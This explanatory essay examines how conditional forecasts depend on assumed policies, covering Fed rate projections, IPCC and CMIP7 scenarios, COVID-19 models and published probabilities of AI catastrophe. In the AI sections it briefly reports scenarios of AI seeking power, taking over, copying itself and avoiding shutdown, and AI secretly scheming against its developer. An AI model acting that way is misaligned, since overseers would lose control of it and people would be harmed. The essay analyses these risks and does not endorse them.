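Four times a year, the members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and the other regional bank presidents submit individual projections. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2023) explains that each participant assumes "appropriate monetary policy", which is the path of interest rates that participant thinks would best serve the Fed's legal goals. In September 2025, the median projection for the appropriate rate was 3.6% at the end of that year and 3.4% at the end of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Post Meeting Press Conference* (2025). The FRED Blog's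 *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, September 2025* (2025), which the St. Louis Fed publishes, warns that such figures are neither a plan nor a decision, though newspapers often report them as the Fed's plan.

Because each participant assumes her own preferred policy, her forecast is partly a recommendation. Suppose two participants agree that a 3% rate would bring 2.4% inflation and 4.2% unemployment, and that a 4% rate would bring 2% inflation and 4.7% unemployment. The one who worries more about jobs submits the first pair of numbers, and the other submits the second. Their forecasts differ only because they prefer different rates, but they appear to disagree about the economy. If the committee settles on 3.5%, both forecasts will have assumed a rate it didn't set.

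Participants with very different fears about inflation may also all project a return to 2%, because each has assumed whatever interest rate would achieve it. The rates they chose are a better guide to how worried they are, but the published tables don't link each participant's rate to her inflation forecast.

Participants can also decline to give a projection. The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026) notes that only 18 of the 19 submitted one that month. Kevin Warsh, the new chair, did not, so the median left out the person with the most influence over the rate.

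### The climate scenarios of 2000

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future emissions in 2000. They assumed widely different paths for population, technology and economic growth, but none included new climate policies. The IPCC assigned them no probabilities and wrote that there was no most likely or "best-guess" scenario. In its next assessment it used them to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100, again without saying which parts of that range were more likely.

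The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that people have to know how likely warming is before they can decide what to do about it, and that users would make up their own probabilities if experts didn't supply them. Many did, as the US government's *Global-Change Scenarios* later recorded, by counting scenarios or treating the whole range as equally likely. Two research groups worked out narrower ranges, which the IPCC (2007) reports as 1.1 to 4.5°C and 1.7 to 4.9°C.

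Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that year. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, but nobody can rerun the twenty-first century. Social trends also depend on one another, so a modeller can't draw population, growth and technology from separate distributions and combine the results. In their view, human choices therefore called for "what if" scenarios.

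This argument proves less than they needed. Dependence between variables makes a probability harder to estimate but not meaningless, and demographers routinely publish probabilities for future populations. Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme gave a better reason for caution in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (2004). People change their behaviour in response to the information they receive, which makes some forecasts self-defeating. Dessai and Hulme called this reflexive behaviour "largely intractable" for prediction, although the fixed-point method can in principle solve the problem if the forecaster knows how governments will react. They saw more promise in combining scenarios for what people do with conditional probabilities for how the climate responds.

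Whether the scenarios needed probabilities depends on who is using them. *Global-Change Scenarios* separates decisions by the intended users from decisions by everyone else. The manager of a port can't affect world emissions, so she can only predict other people's climate policies, and she can use a probability of high emissions when deciding how high to build a sea wall. Ministers negotiating a climate treaty, however, are choosing the emissions. If their advisers leave out the high scenarios because strict policies will probably prevent them, the ministers may conclude that strict policies are unnecessary, even though the advisers' figures assumed the ministers would adopt them.

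The same minister may need both kinds of figure. Her negotiations can help decide other countries' emissions, but when she sets her own country's policy, she has to forecast what those countries will do. Similarly, the laboratory director with two rivals needs the 30% chance that both will wait only when she is deciding alone.

Some decisions don't need a precise probability. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) proposed starting from the available options, finding the futures in which each does badly, and asking how likely those futures would have to be to change the choice. Suppose a sea wall costs 10 and saves 50 if the sea rises fast. It is worth building if a fast rise is more than 20% likely, and managers who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is above 20%. This method works less well when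 estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

### From "business as usual" to the scenarios of 2026

Readers may assign their own probability to a scenario published without one. Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, noted that the set published in 2000 had no "business as usual" scenario, but that one author had given that name to the scenario with the highest emissions. Scientists and journalists used the name much more widely for RCP8.5, a scenario published in 2011 in which the world burns enormous amounts of coal. As a result, readers mistook an extreme case for the expected one.

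In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called the emissions scenario RCP8.5 a highly unlikely worst case and asked for scenarios to be assigned probabilities. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert objected in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), much as IPCC authors had two decades earlier.

In April, van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the seven newest scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. The scenarios still have no probabilities, but they no longer include a world without climate policy. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, explains that governments instead keep the policies they had implemented by 2025 unchanged in the "medium" scenario and roll them back in the "high" one. He calculates that the medium scenario leads to 2.9°C of warming by 2100 (5–95% range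 2.2 to 3.9°C) and the high one to 3.3°C.

That range covers uncertainty about the climate if policies don't change, but not the chance that governments will change them. The scenarios' designers warn against treating "medium" as the most likely outcome. This approach is close to what Dessai and Hulme recommended.

The old top scenario led to about 1.7°C more warming than current policies do. Hausfather attributes roughly 0.7°C of the difference to real progress in cutting emissions, and the rest to the scenario never having been very likely. In May, President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" (Science Feedback, *What is RCP8.5?*). McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Trump’s false claims about the IPCC and ‘RCP8.5’ climate scenario* that the IPCC had made no such admission. Trump mistook a conditional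 projection for a prediction, as did the people who called RCP8.5 business as usual.

### Half a million deaths if nobody did anything

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures and people didn't change their behaviour, a scenario they called unlikely. They also estimated that isolating the sick, quarantining their households and shielding the elderly would roughly halve the deaths, and that much stricter measures would reduce them further.

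A week later the British government ordered people to stay at home. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below 20,000. Several commentators said he had abandoned his forecast of half a million. He answered that he hadn't revised anything, since the lower figure was for a lockdown and the higher one was for no controls.

The lower figure was wrong. About 40,000 people had died by the end of June, and the figure could be tested against that toll because the condition it assumed had roughly come true. The 510,000 figure was harder to test because it assumed that Britain would do nothing, which didn't happen.

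### Checking a projection whose condition never came true

Researchers can test such a projection by running the same model with the policies the government actually adopted. Ken Rice, Ben Wynne, Victoria Martin and Graeme Ackland did this in the *BMJ* in October 2020, using Imperial's published code. They found that the model would have matched the course of deaths well if each infected person had initially passed the virus to about 3.5 others, rather than the 2.4 Ferguson's team used for its main figures. A more contagious virus infects more people if nobody tries to stop it, so this suggests the projection of 510,000 was, if anything, too low.

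Rice and colleagues chose 3.5 after seeing the deaths, which weakens the test. A model with an adjustable number can match one curve without correctly predicting what would have happened under another policy. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the model's inputs separately. For example, antibody surveys help estimate the share of infected people who die, whatever the government does.

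Modellers can also make their projections easier to test by writing down the assumptions in advance. Since December 2020 the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under the same written assumptions. Most rounds combined two unknowns, such as whether vaccine uptake was high or low and whether a new variant arrived, to give four scenarios. Howerton and colleagues evaluated nearly 1.8 million of these projections in *Nature Communications* in 2023. They first compared each scenario's assumptions with what had happened, then judged the projections separately for the periods in which the assumptions had stayed close to reality.

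The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until an unanticipated variant made them obsolete. During those periods, the teams' combined projections were more reliable than any single model, and the outcomes fell inside the stated ranges about as often as they should have. This is good evidence that people can make useful conditional projections of an epidemic, at least over a few months. Judging the projections only over those periods also separates failures caused by a bad model from failures caused by a condition that didn't hold, which a simple comparison with the death toll would mix up.

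A scenario that was never close to reality can't be scored directly. If a team's projections were accurate for the scenarios that came true, readers have some reason to trust its projections for other scenarios, but less reason the more those scenarios differ from anything that has happened. One accurate projection also doesn't prove that the team was right about the difference a policy makes, since its projection for the alternative might have been badly wrong.

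### Rules for reporting such figures

Anyone who reports a conditional figure should always put the condition next to the number. Ferguson's team stated its condition clearly, but many readers remembered only the half million deaths. The condition should also be dated and specific. Readers can notice when a government has departed from "policies implemented by 2025", but "business as usual" can mean almost anything.

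Forecasters should give a second figure under a different policy where they can. By comparing the Bank of England's two projections, readers could see how much the Bank thought the interest rate mattered. If a figure comes with a range, readers also need to know whether the range accounts for possible changes of policy.

What a forecaster should hold fixed depends on the audience, as it did for the port manager and the ministers. A forecaster addressing both kinds of reader can publish a figure for each policy and a separate forecast of which policy will be adopted, the approach that suited the laboratory director.

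Forecasters who assume the policy they favour should say so, and also give their forecast under the policy they expect to be adopted. Otherwise, the head of an AI laboratory could report a low risk "under appropriate safety measures" while expecting nobody to take them. Forecasters should also publish their assumptions and methods in enough detail for someone else to rerun the forecast later with the policy that governments or companies chose.

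## What published AI catastrophe figures assume about policy

People who publish a probability of AI catastrophe seldom say which policies they assume, so readers have to work out from the wording whether the figure allows for new laws, pauses in AI development and safety research. The Congressional Budget Office, by contrast, tells readers which policies its projections hold fixed.

### Figures that already include a response

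The philosopher Toby Ord was unusually explicit about the response his estimates assume. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 6 from all causes. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and permanent collapse. He wrote that he had "made allowances for the fact that we will likely respond". He compared the century to Russian roulette with two bullets, and said he expected people to remove one before pulling the trigger. Two bullets in six chambers make a risk of 1 in 3, so he thought the likely response would roughly halve the total risk.

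Ord gave no separate figure for the risk from AI if nobody responds to it, but that figure would have to be higher than 1 in 10. Quoting his 1 in 10 as the risk of doing nothing therefore understates his view. When he revisited the book in 2024, he said that much had changed in AI but the overall risk had not clearly risen or fallen.

Joe Carlsmith also averaged over what people might do, although this is harder to see. His 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

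| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that plans strategically and could seek power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
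| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Several of them rely on guesses about policy. The incentives in the second row depend partly on the law, and the fifth row depends on whether governments react to early accidents. A treaty that halved both of those probabilities would cut the result to 1.3%.

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022. When he announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, he wrote, without giving a timeframe, that the technology such companies are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future.

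### Figures that depend on a condition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state a conditional claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, and in the book they limit the claim to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". If anyone builds that, they consider the death of everyone on Earth all but certain. The title leaves open how likely anyone is to build it, and they argue that governments should make sure nobody does. A reader who accepted their claim with 98% confidence, but thought a treaty had a 70% chance of holding, would have an overall p(doom) of about 29%.

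They haven't withdrawn the claim. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* by giving away copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". People who thought extinction was certain whatever anyone did would have little reason to fight. The condition also means that the book's near-certainty no longer applies directly if laboratories have moved to very different methods by the time they can build superintelligence.

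In 2019, Rohin Shah, who later led safety research at Google DeepMind, told the research group AI Impacts that there was about a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by AI working against people, even if those most worried about the long-term future did nothing more to prevent it. The remaining 10% assumes that ordinary developers would still fix many problems as they came across them, so it isn't the risk if nobody works on safety at all.

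Forecasts of when AI will arrive can also depend on assumptions about policy. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median arrival of superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions", then urges people to campaign for a pause or sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Shortening the forecast to "superintelligence by 2028" would make it look as if Jurkovic expected the campaign to fail.

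Speakers sometimes give a probability and then add that it depends on what people do. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three and said, "It depends on what we do next". EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) took both statements from a recording of the event. His figure may have been an average over everything people might do next, or it may have assumed the present course, with the remark adding that a better one exists. He was asking for a slowdown of the largest training runs, which fits either reading.

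### Figures with no stated assumption

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that AI smarter than humans will kill everyone at about 50%. Irving has been chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the government, so his work may affect the risk. His estimate defines the event clearly but includes no deadline or mention of policy.

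People can add assumptions to a figure when they repeat it, as happened with Dario Amodei's. In a 2023 podcast he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, including through misuse and war as well as AI that escapes control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, then listed this range beside Elon Musk's 20%. When an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cited that report for "a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades". The Axios report quotes no deadline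 from him, and "really, really badly" could include many outcomes besides extinction.

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of civilisation-level damage unless there was quick and intelligent intervention, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That condition doesn't clarify whether his 25% estimate assumed such intervention or its absence. The difference matters in his case because he runs one of the companies that would have to intervene.

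In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC there was a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. He repeated the range on CNN in August 2026, and Scribner quotes him adding that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". In 2024 he explained that his own reasoning led him to more than 50%, but that he lowered his figure to 10–20% because other well-informed people were less worried. Averaging his public figure with theirs therefore counts their opinions twice. He hasn't said what he assumes governments will do.

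Even a careful speaker can give several figures, each for a different outcome. In 2023 the safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He also estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of somebody building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in the same period. A journalist could truthfully have reported his p(doom) as 20% or as 46%.

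### What surveys ask

Surveys at least put the same words to everyone, though those words rarely mention policy. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it contacted. It asked randomly chosen groups for the probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, in three different ways:

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
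|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control future AI causing it | 10% | 19% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, probably because naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine. If five extra words can double the median, a change from 5% to 10% between surveys is weak evidence that opinions have changed. The researchers who answered also had to decide for themselves whether to account for regulation.

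The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to see whether people would converge given time and a reason to argue. Hadshar recounts that it included 80 "superforecasters", who have strong records on short-term questions, and 89 experts in various fields. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. Months of discussion did little to bring the groups' estimates closer.

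The Forecasting Research Institute tried to explain this gap in a smaller study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, with 22 people who disagreed sharply. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to narrow the difference between their forecasts by only about one percentage point. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. So the groups disagreed far more about this century than about whether AI would eventually do great harm.

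The institute's newest survey varies the speed of AI progress. In May and June 2026 it asked its regular panel of experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans. The medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the row without a condition comes from its September post:

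| Progress by 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI progress might be slow because governments held it back or because the methods stopped improving, and the survey doesn't distinguish between the two. The experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030, and some thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill so many. Their 2% by 2050, like Ord's 1 in 10, therefore includes some of the response that a reader might want to argue for.

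### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks AI systems similar questions. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) takes the median forecast of four leading models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. On 10 September 2026, the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Harford reports under 5% for 2050. The models make new forecasts every week, so the median may have fallen before he looked it up.

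These headline figures don't assume any particular policy, so each model has to estimate what governments and AI companies, including its own developer, will do. One of AIRO's conditional forecasts assumes that AI capabilities will grow faster over the next six months than the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast. Under that assumption, the models' risk estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4, which would take a 0.47% estimate to 0.67%. The institute's white paper also includes preliminary forecasts under different policies.

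The case for trusting AIRO is that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test in July 2026. But researchers can score forecasters, whether human or AI, only on questions whose answers are known, and none of those resembles the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050.

### The same experts, with and without safeguards

For anyone choosing a policy, the most useful studies ask the same people for the risk under two policies. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are without adding any measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective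 efforts to reduce those risks. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 from each of 24 sources, among them:

| Source of the catastrophe | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are far higher than the 0.3% that the institute's panel gave for 2030, mainly because they refer to a different event. Saeri and colleagues included any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The institute's experts also gave a high figure when the threshold was low. They put the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%.

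The gap between the two columns is the study's most valuable result, but it is only approximate. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different packages. One expert could have had a licensing law in mind and another voluntary tests. The study therefore suggests that moderate effort could remove nearly half of the risk from dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't show which measures a government should adopt. Readers also can't add up the rows, because one disaster could belong to several of them.

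The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* estimates how much specific measures would reduce the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It draws on forecasts from 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert thought the risk would fall back to 0.4%, cancelling about nine tenths of the increase, if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

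The same study shows how quickly a baseline can go out of date. The experts said the annual risk would be 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this to happen after 2030, so they largely assumed it hadn't happened when they gave their baseline of 0.3%. But the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it in April 2025. By the experts' own estimates, the annual risk was then closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

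In an earlier workshop, held in 2023, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute asked forecasters how American policies might affect the path to very powerful AI, but not how they would affect the chance of catastrophe. The forecasters put the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards AI hardware. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative. The number of developers is easier to predict than extinction, but policymakers then also need an estimate of how much that number affects the risk.

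Sorted by what they hold fixed, the figures look like this:

| What the figure holds fixed | Example | Event and deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it averages over every response | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 10% |
| Current practice | Delphi panel, 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% |
| No extra effort by people focused on long-term risk | Shah, 2019 | Catastrophe from AI acting against people, no deadline | about 10% |
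| Superintelligence built with present methods | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies, no deadline | nearly 100% |
| Named safeguards, with AI that helps novices make viruses | Biology experts, 2025 | Epidemic killing over 100,000 people in 2028 | 0.4% |
| Not stated | Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies, no deadline | about 50% |

Most of these rows concern different events or periods. Yudkowsky and Soares give a figure for the same event as Irving, but theirs is conditional on somebody building superintelligence with present methods, while Irving states no such condition. The last column therefore does not rank these people from optimist to pessimist.

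### Same figure, different policies

Suppose four people are asked about a treaty that would halt work on superintelligence. The numbers are invented:

| | Chance of the treaty | Risk with it | Risk without it | p(doom) | Wants the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 1% | 21% | 3% | Yes |
| Ben | 10% | 1% | 21% | 19% | Yes |
| Carla | 10% | 19% | 19% | 19% | No |
| Dev | 10% | 1% | 21% | 19% | No |

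Ana and Ben agree completely about the technology and the treaty. Ana's p(doom) is 3%, a sixth of Ben's, only because she has more faith in diplomats. If newspapers reported her figure as a reason to stop worrying, they would be using her confidence in the treaty as an argument against signing it. Carla has the same p(doom) as Ben but sees no point in a treaty because she thinks countries would cheat.

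Dev agrees with Ben about every probability but still opposes the treaty, because he thinks a world without superintelligence would be a terrible loss. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) makes a similar case, accepting a moderate existential risk but arguing that never developing superintelligence would be worse, and that a pause would scare off investors and make the work very hard to restart. No forecast of catastrophe could settle Dev and Ben's disagreement, which also depends on how much good superintelligence would do.

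People with different figures can also favor similar policies. Amodei has given a figure of 25%, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We need to slow down." Turner's figure is one in three, and he wants the largest training runs to slow down.

### Whether to ask for the number at all

Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He notes that people often make predictions as small talk, or to attract attention and build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast can leave out what matters. He recalls a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask what kind of machine would supply it. By the 1980s and 1990s, personal computers supplied much of it. A correct p(doom) could likewise leave a minister with no idea which kind of disaster to prepare for.

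Defenders of the number reply that words are even less precise, since two researchers can both call the risk "high" when one means 2% and the other 70%. A figure at least separates people who think extinction is a real possibility from those who think it is fanciful, which often explains why they disagree about policy. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball debated superintelligence, Tegmark put the risk at over 90% and Ball put it at under 0.1%. Knowing this made the rest of the argument easier for listeners to follow. This is a good reason to ask for a rough figure, but not to argue over whether it should be 30% or 40%.

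*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that any probability above 1% would already make AI the largest existential risk, and that a higher figure would hardly change which safety projects deserve money. Someone who sets such priorities for a living replied that credible figures are critical to budgets, and that whether a policy does good or harm can even depend on them.

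The reply is right about policies whose side effects grow with the risk. Suppose that racing to build AI first would prevent 5 percentage points of risk from a hostile rival but raise the risk of an accident by half. Accident risks of 2% and 40% are both well above 1%, but racing looks worthwhile at 2%, where it adds one point, and is a terrible idea at 40%, where it adds twenty.

For many other decisions, the size of the reduction matters more than the starting level. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety without having settled on a p(doom). Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That figure is the same whether the risk starts at 5% or 50%. The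 starting level still matters to Gowers, though. He admits he had avoided the subject partly because a 30% chance of extinction within five years, which "in some circles is not an extreme position", would make it hard to face his young grandson without working to reduce the risk.

Yudkowsky dislikes the number, though his own views did much to popularize it. He suggests that people who want to learn how others think should ask for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction". This question is more useful because people have to say what would prevent extinction, not just predict how likely it is. Ben and Carla, who both say 19%, would give different answers.

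Critics found several faults in it. It doesn't specify whose policy it means, and a treaty among all governments is very different from a rule inside one laboratory. Several policies might work together even if none is sufficient or necessary alone. Above all, no policy reduces the risk to zero, so "sufficient" depends on an unstated probability. One person might call a policy sufficient if it left a 10% risk of extinction, while another would insist on 0.1%.

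Researchers who plan safety work say they need to know the risk under each strategy, given some assumption about how hard the problem is. For example, they might compare a careful company that has a three-year lead with the same company when rivals are close behind, first assuming that its AI is secretly scheming against it and then assuming that it isn't. Estimates in this form make the policy as clear as Yudkowsky's question does, but they take much longer to explain than a single number or a single policy, which is probably why interviewers don't ask for them.

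Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that an outside or government agency run AI forecasters with read-only access to each laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next one to twelve months if the laboratory carried on with its current and planned research. A high enough estimate would trigger regulation. Because the forecasts assume that the research continues as planned, they would not become wrong if the regulator intervened.

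## Learning that a policy was adopted versus adopting it

"The risk if we pause" is ambiguous in the same way as the risk if a laboratory waits. The evidential reading, P(D | a), is the risk one would expect on learning of a pause. The interventional reading is the risk that would result from bringing a pause about. Judea Pearl writes it as P(D | do(a)), where the "do-operator" marks that someone intervenes to set the policy.

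The two probabilities differ when another factor affects both whether a pause happens and how dangerous AI is. Suppose the world is either cooperative, with governments and companies that mostly trust one another, or racing, and nobody can yet tell which.

| | Cooperative world | Racing world |
|---|---|---|
| How likely it is | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a pause happens | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 2% | 14% |
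| Risk of catastrophe without one | 4% | 16% |

A pause lowers the risk by two points in either world. A newspaper reader learns that a pause has happened. Pauses are four times as common in cooperative worlds, so she becomes 80% sure she lives in one and puts the risk at 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 14% = 4.4%. If she had learned that there was no pause, she would have been 80% sure she lived in a racing world and put the risk at 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 16% = 13.6%.

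Suppose instead that a court imposes a pause, whatever companies and governments want. The order is not evidence that the world is cooperative, so the probability that it is stays at 50%. The risk is then 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 14% = 8%. If the court prevented any pause, the risk would be 10%.

| | With a pause | Without a pause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what happened | 4.4% | 13.6% | 9.2 points |
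| Imposing it | 8% | 10% | 2 points |

Learning that a pause was adopted lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe by 9.2 points, but the pause itself causes only 2 points of that drop. The other 7.2 points reflect what its adoption indicates about the world. A government whose threshold for a pause is a 5-point reduction in risk would impose one if it relied on the 9.2-point figure, which would be a mistake by its own standards.

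The error can also go in the opposite direction, as with the laboratory that tends to pause only after alarming tests. Suppose that such tests indicate the riskier world, and that laboratories pause 80% of the time after them and 20% of the time otherwise. With the same risks as before, someone who learns of a pause should put the risk at 11.6%, and someone who learns that there was none should put it at 6.4%. Pausing still lowers the risk by two percentage points in each world, but it appears to raise the risk by 5.2 points. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 both followed incidents, so anyone who judged their effect by comparing paused months with ordinary ones could easily make this mistake.

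### Averaging over the background

If k stands for a background condition, such as a cooperative world, the two readings are

P(D | a) = Σ P(D | a, k) P(k | a)

P(D | do(a)) = Σ P(D | a, k) P(k)

Both formulas average the risk over the possible backgrounds and differ only in the weights. One formula weights each background by how likely it is once we learn of the pause, and the other by how likely it was before we learned of it.

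*Causal Models*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Pearl's method, which starts from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the pause example, the kind of world has arrows to the pause and the risk, and the pause has an arrow to the risk. Imposing a pause removes only the arrow from the kind of world to the pause.

The second formula gives the right answer only if the analyst picks the right background conditions. Under Pearl's "back-door criterion", these conditions must block every route by which something else could link the pause to the outcome, and none of them may be an effect of the pause. For example, public opinion might make pauses more likely and also make companies more careful, so an analyst who ignored it would overestimate how much the pause helps. But if a pause would persuade rivals to slow down, that is part of the pause's effect, and holding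 the rivals' pace fixed would leave it out.

Suppose there was no pause, a disaster followed, and the survivors want to know whether a pause would have prevented it. They should update on what happened before they imagine the pause. A disaster without a pause makes it 94% likely that the world was racing. Even so, the figures in the example show only that the chance that a pause would have prevented this disaster is between 15% and 100%. The low end assumes that a pause never causes a disaster that would otherwise not have happened. The risks in the table could be the same if pauses prevented many disasters and caused nearly as many others, but then a pause would have been much more likely to prevent this one.

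### AI timelines with the other catastrophes left out

People make the same mistake when forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They often ask for a date "conditional on no other catastrophe happening first". Scott Garrabrant's *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* explains why this is usually the wrong question.

Garrabrant imagines Alice, who would expect AGI within the next 100 years, with every year equally likely, if nothing else could go wrong. Her median would then be 50 years. She would also expect a nuclear war within the next 100 years, with the same even spread, if AGI didn't come first. Whichever happens first prevents the other.

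If someone asks Alice for her median date for AGI *given* that no nuclear war comes first, she has to give more weight to early dates, because AGI in year 10 has a 90% chance of coming before the war and AGI in year 90 has only a 10% chance. Garrabrant gives 33 years, but that is the mean. The median is about 29 years, the t at which 1 − (1 − t/100)² = ½. This answer makes it look as if the risk of war brings AGI forward by two decades, although Alice doesn't think war would speed it up. The questioner probably wanted 50 years, the median she would give if someone could remove the danger of war.

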